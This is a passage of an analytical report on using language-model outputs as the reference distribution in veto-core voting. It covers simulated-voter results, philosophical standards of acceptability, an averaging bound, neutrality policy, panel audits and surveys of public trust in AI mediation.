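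| Healthcare | 0.0050 | 0.0113 | 0.0048 | 0.0013 |

The score of 0.2775 for conservative voters on abortion is very poor. A statement would score 0.28 if, for example, all 100 voters preferred the same 28 statements to it. The model did much better for progressive voters, scoring 0.0185, not far from the 0.0103 for a mixed electorate. On abortion and the environment, the generated statements did badly only for conservatives. There was almost no difference between the two groups on the Electoral College or trust in institutions, and on healthcare the statements suited conservatives slightly better. Chooi and colleagues had expected the statements to do badly whenever the voters were mostly on one side, because developers train models to suit the general population.

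Chooi and colleagues also scored randomly chosen statements by personas outside the election. On abortion, these statements averaged 0.1360 with conservative voters, and the model's attempt at common ground was about twice as bad. With progressive voters, they averaged 0.2205, and the model's attempt was far better.

More information about the voters helped, but not always enough. On abortion, the conservative score fell from 0.2775 to 0.2313 when the model read 20 statements from the election, to 0.1980 when it also saw how 20 voters ranked them, and to 0.1065 when it read the voters' personas instead of the rankings. Veto by consumption, which chose one of the 20 existing statements, scored 0.0013. Chooi and colleagues got those statements by having the model play these conservatives one at a time, so the model could write a statement acceptable to most of them. It did much worse when it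 had to find a common position for them.

The voters in this test were simulated, which may exaggerate the gap, because simulated partisans tend to agree with their own side more than real ones do. The keyword search that sorted the personas may also widen the gap. It classed personas as progressive based on words such as "environmentalist", so some of the difference on the environment comes from the sorting.

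The test also concerns single statements from a post-trained model, not a reference distribution. But a statement written from the topic alone is one draw from the distribution organisers would get by using the same model and prompt for D. Suppose that only 10% of such draws on abortion were acceptable to conservatives. An all-conservative electorate that agreed on those statements could still use them to block all the others, because a unanimous electorate can block with any set that has positive mass. If conservatives made up 60% of the voters, they would need a set with mass above 0.40 to do this, but would have only 0.10. The model's lean would therefore do more harm in an ordinary divided electorate than in the test's one-sided electorates.

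## How people who disagree could accept one distribution

Chooi and colleagues require the reference distribution D to be "broadly acceptable to the voters" but don't define the phrase. It could mean that voters actually accept D, that nobody could reasonably reject it, or that voters agreed to the procedure that produced it. A distribution can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

### Three meanings of "broadly acceptable"

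Actual acceptance is the easiest to check, because organisers can run a survey. But people may accept a distribution only because it helps them win. In the 60/40 electorate, 60% would approve masses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on a, b and c, since their favourite, a, then wins. Such acceptance may not last. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls uses the term modus vivendi for an arrangement that people keep only while the balance of power suits them. A side with 70% of the votes can tolerate a mass of 0.35 on its position, because 0.7 and 0.35 add up to more than 1 and it wins. If its support falls to 60%, the sum is only 0.95, so it loses and has no further reason to accept D.

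T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a stricter standard, on which an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare one person's objection to a principle with other people's objections to the alternatives. Many small objections cannot together outweigh a large one. This standard counts clearly against a lopsided D. A side with a mass of 0.05 can object that it needs more than 95% of the votes. If D gave both sides 0.5, the other side would lose its advantage but would still need only a majority, so its objection is weaker.

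The standard is harder to apply to the 60/40 electorate. If D is made of first-place votes, each minority voter gets their last choice. With equal weights, the compromise c wins and each majority voter gets their second choice. This favours equal weights, since getting one's last choice sounds worse, but a majority voter who thinks the compromise is morally wrong may have just as strong an objection.

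Rawls adds a condition on the reasons people give. He argues that a constitution is legitimate only if free and equal citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse its essentials, whatever their religion or philosophy. Under this condition, organisers could defend a distribution by saying that every voter supplied an equal part of it, but not by claiming that it favours the truth about abortion. Rawls applied the condition to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so a vote on a speed limit might not have to meet it.

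James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), look for agreement on the rules instead of the results. They imagine people choosing what share of the votes future decisions will need. A higher share lowers the risk that others will impose a harmful decision on you, but makes agreement slower and harder to reach. Each person prefers the share that minimizes the total of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement. Since people don't know which side they will be on in future votes, they might all agree to a rule that lets some of them lose.

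Buchanan and Tullock's argument could also apply to D, because a reference distribution sets the share of votes each position needs. But their voters choose one share for a whole class of decisions, whereas D can set a different share for every position. If people can predict whose position will need more votes, they lose the uncertainty that made agreement possible.

### Voting on the distribution

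Voters who disagree about D could vote on it. If they use the veto core again, they need a second distribution to determine how much each candidate distribution counts. If they disagree about that one, they need a third, and so on.

The higher levels can be just as lopsided as the first. Suppose the 60/40 electorate has to choose between masses of (0.6, 0.4, 0) on a, b and c, which elect a, and masses of (0.05, 0.65, 0.3), which elect b. The majority wants the first distribution and the minority the second. If the second-level distribution puts a mass of 0.7 on the minority's preferred distribution, the minority can block the majority's, because 0.7 is more than the majority's 0.6 share of the voters. Then b wins, although 60% of voters rank it last.

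Switching to another voting rule ends the regress. A majority vote between two distributions needs no reference distribution, but voters who already know the topic will choose the distribution that elects their favourite. The 60% then get a, and the veto core no longer protects the minority. Buchanan and Tullock would require unanimity for a constitutional rule. Organisers would then need a fallback in case agreement fails, and the side that benefits from the fallback could refuse every offer. If the fallback is equal weights, for example, c wins and the minority has no reason to accept a distribution that elects a.

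A better reply is to settle on D, or a method for producing it, before anyone knows the topic. A group can accept too little mass on one issue if it expects extra mass on others. But people can already look up which way most models lean, so some groups will expect too little mass on most issues. The organisers also have to prevent whoever chooses the topics from picking ones where D favours that person's side.

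Drawing lots between the two candidate distributions would treat both sides alike, but either a or b would win and the compromise, c, could not. Averaging the distributions gives masses of 0.325, 0.525 and 0.15, and c wins. So it can be better to combine distributions than to choose between them.

### How much a disagreement can matter

We can bound how much people lose by averaging their distributions. We derived this bound ourselves, using only Chooi and colleagues' definition of critical epsilon. Let r be the largest difference between the masses that two distributions, D₁ and D₂, give to the same set. As shown earlier, an alternative's critical epsilon differs by at most r between D₁ and D₂, because D affects a coalition's value only through the mass of the set the coalition prefers.

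Now let M be the average of D₁ and D₂. On every set, M is halfway between them and so differs from each by at most r/2. Therefore, for any alternative,

critical epsilon under D₁ or D₂ ≤ critical epsilon under M + r/2.

On a finite list, some alternative always has a critical epsilon of 0 under M, so its critical epsilon is at most r/2 under both sides' distributions. For example, if the two distributions never differ by more than 0.10, some alternative has a critical epsilon of at most 0.05 under both. With infinitely many alternatives, we can get as close to r/2 as we like. The organisers can easily sample from M by tossing a coin before each draw to decide which distribution to use.

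Averaging helps less when there are more views. If k distributions differ from one another by at most r, their average differs from each of them by at most r(k − 1)/k. This bound is r/2 for two distributions and 0.9r for ten.

The value of r can be misleading when the alternatives are texts. Two language models will almost never write the same paragraph, so the set of all paragraphs that one of them tends to write may have a mass near 1 under that model and near 0 under the other. Then r is close to 1 and the bound is useless. But the derivation only uses sets of alternatives that some coalition prefers to another alternative. If voters care about positions, not wording, the organisers can compare the mass each model gives to each position. These masses may be similar even if the models never write the same sentence.

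The 60/40 electorate shows the limits of this approach. Suppose some people want equal weights and others want first-place votes to set the weights. The two distributions differ most on c, which has a mass of 1/3 under equal weights and 0 under first-place votes, so r is 1/3.

| Distribution | Critical epsilon of a | Critical epsilon of b | Critical epsilon of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0 |
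| First-place votes (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Average (0.467, 0.367, 0.167) | 0 | 0.233 | 0.067 |
| Worse of the first two rows | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.200 |

The majority's favourite, a, wins under the average, and also if we choose the alternative whose worse score under the two distributions is lowest. Both tests treat the distributions identically, but one distribution already favours the majority, so the tests preserve part of that advantage.

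Averaging also rewards people for proposing extreme distributions. If the supporters of equal weights instead propose masses of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the average becomes 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and c wins. The method is therefore safer when the distributions come from people with no stake in the result.

### What counts as politically even-handed

People might accept a model's output as D more easily if they agreed that the model was politically even-handed. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), defines this for the models the US government buys. It directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second requires models to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in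 partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. It restates the principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request a use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report violations. They may also request the results of bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) had cited both principles in a policy letter as ones that agencies must enforce when buying language models.

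These rules don't apply to a town or a citizens' assembly, and they would be a poor test of D because they focus on what developers intend and disclose. A developer could sell a model that gives one side's position a mass of 0.05 without meaning to favour anyone. Another developer might deliberately adjust a model until both sides had 0.5. That could count as building in a political judgment, although disclosing the adjustment would probably satisfy the order.

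The order's examples are also politically contested. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. People who regard these as facts about society are unlikely to consider a model even-handed if it avoids them. Supporters of the order can reply that some developers had already taken a side, and the order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings.

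*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar definition from Rawls, under which the state must not do anything intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (a view of what is right and good) over another. Rawls thought it impracticable to require equal effects as well, because any constitution will help some doctrines gain followers. Someone choosing D has a weaker excuse for ignoring effects, because they can work out in advance from the masses how many votes each position would need against a given rival.

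Fisher and colleagues argue that complete even-handedness is impossible. Any response to a political question takes some position, moderate views are positions too, and silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check a developer's intentions or predict all the consequences of a response. But Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating even-handedness as a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it.

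Some of these methods don't suit a reference distribution. If the model refused political questions, its refusals in D would deprive small groups of their veto, as off-topic texts do. Presenting every reasonable view in each response would fill D with balanced overviews. It would be more useful to combine several models with different leanings, or to have the model give the same output whoever is asking, so that both sides can check the same distribution.

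The idea of degrees suits D well. Because r limits how much each side loses by accepting a distribution close to the one it wanted, the two sides don't have to find one that favours nobody.

### Choosing and auditing a distribution

A representative panel could approve a model and prompt on behalf of all the voters. I know of no test of this for a reference distribution, but Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried something similar for training a model in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They chose 145 people from a larger pool of raters by sortition, the random selection with quotas that citizens' assemblies use. Small models trained on this panel's preferences scored better than models trained on the whole pool when judged against 75 principles drawn from a representative US panel. So the choice of panel can change a model's behaviour, but the researchers didn't test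 whether people outside the panel would accept the result.

Their quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, but not political views. That would be a serious gap in a panel choosing D. If the panel were otherwise random, a party supported by 40% of the public could easily end up with 32% or 48% of the seats.

The panel would also need a voting rule. Under simple majority rule, the majority could choose a distribution that suits its own side. The panel could instead use one of Dong and colleagues' rules to approve several distributions, then choose among them by lot. Under their Approval-Weighted Veto Core, a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of it. They also require every exclusion to be traceable to the voters or options responsible, so the panel could explain why it had rejected a distribution. If the list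 of candidates is finite, the veto rule starts by weighting them equally, so whoever writes the list still has some influence.

Running such a panel takes expertise. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

Mixing several models would make the organisers less dependent on one developer. A position's mass in the mixture is a weighted average of its masses in the individual models, so if three models give a position 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, no mixture of them can give it 0.40. Most models lean the same way, so mixing them will not remove the lean. Mixing does help when some models omit a position. If one of four equally weighted models writes a position 20% of the time and the other three never write it, the position has a mass of 0.05 in the mixture.

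The organisers could also publish a sample of statements before the vote, so that people can judge D without understanding probabilities. They would need a standard for a fair sample. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes that the statements should, on average, reflect the balance of majority and minority opinion in the group, while individual statements explore different compromises. The original Habermas machine did nothing to ensure this beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

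This standard is reasonable under the Schulze rule, but under the veto core it would count a majority twice, as happens when D consists of the voters' favourites.

An audit would measure how much of D each group finds acceptable. The blocking threshold could serve as the pass mark, since a united group can keep out everything it rejects if those statements have less mass than its share of the voters. Suppose three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the electorate, and the statements they reject have masses of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35. The two larger groups are protected but the smallest is not, so the organisers would have to revise the prompt or the mixture.

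If the groups include every voter, don't overlap and all pass, the masses they reject add up to less than 1, so some statements are acceptable to everyone. Without slack, the core contains only such statements. But if no statement is acceptable to every group, the rejected masses add up to at least 1, so at least one group fails and is left unprotected. Changing D can only change which group that is. Abortion may well be such a case.

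If everyone can tolerate one bland sentence, a D that contains only that sentence passes the audit, so the organisers should also require some minimum mass for every position with substantial support. Even then, the audit protects only the groups that someone thought to include, and people who know its purpose have a reason to reject statements they could tolerate.

### Whether people trust AI mediators

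Even a well-designed distribution may not win acceptance if people distrust AI in politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in public deliberation and randomly assigned each task to AI or to humans. When AI did the task, people's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations), and their rating of the expected quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations).

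These average effects are small, but people were especially wary of using AI to summarise arguments and aggregate opinions, two tasks central to methods like the Habermas machine. Respondents who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance. If sceptics don't take part, both the electorate and any distribution built from it will underrepresent them.

The respondents had only read about AI mediation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that participants in the Habermas machine study rated the machine's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. Experience with AI mediation may therefore reduce distrust, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people have to decide whether to join before they have tried it.

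Results from general surveys are mixed, partly because the questions differ. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But in one of the project's survey rounds, with about 1,000 people, only 38% trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. The project also found that people trusted chatbots but not the companies that build them, which is a problem if a company's model supplies D.

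The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), which covers 33 countries, found that more than four in ten people think AI could help governments improve services or cut costs. Fewer are confident that governments will ensure safeguards such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. In the United States, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 9% of people were highly confident in the reliability of information from AI. Neither survey asked about a reference distribution.

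Acceptance matters most among people who lose the vote. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment with 181 online participants on workplace policies such as the minimum wage. All participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore a display of other participants' predicted positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them, saw the process as more legitimate and reported more trust, although the display didn't consistently make them more willing to engage with others.

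Organisers could use a similar display to show which voters' views a distribution came from. But the display might increase acceptance of a lopsided distribution as much as acceptance of a fair one. Losers who felt better about the process would still have the same reasons to reject D.
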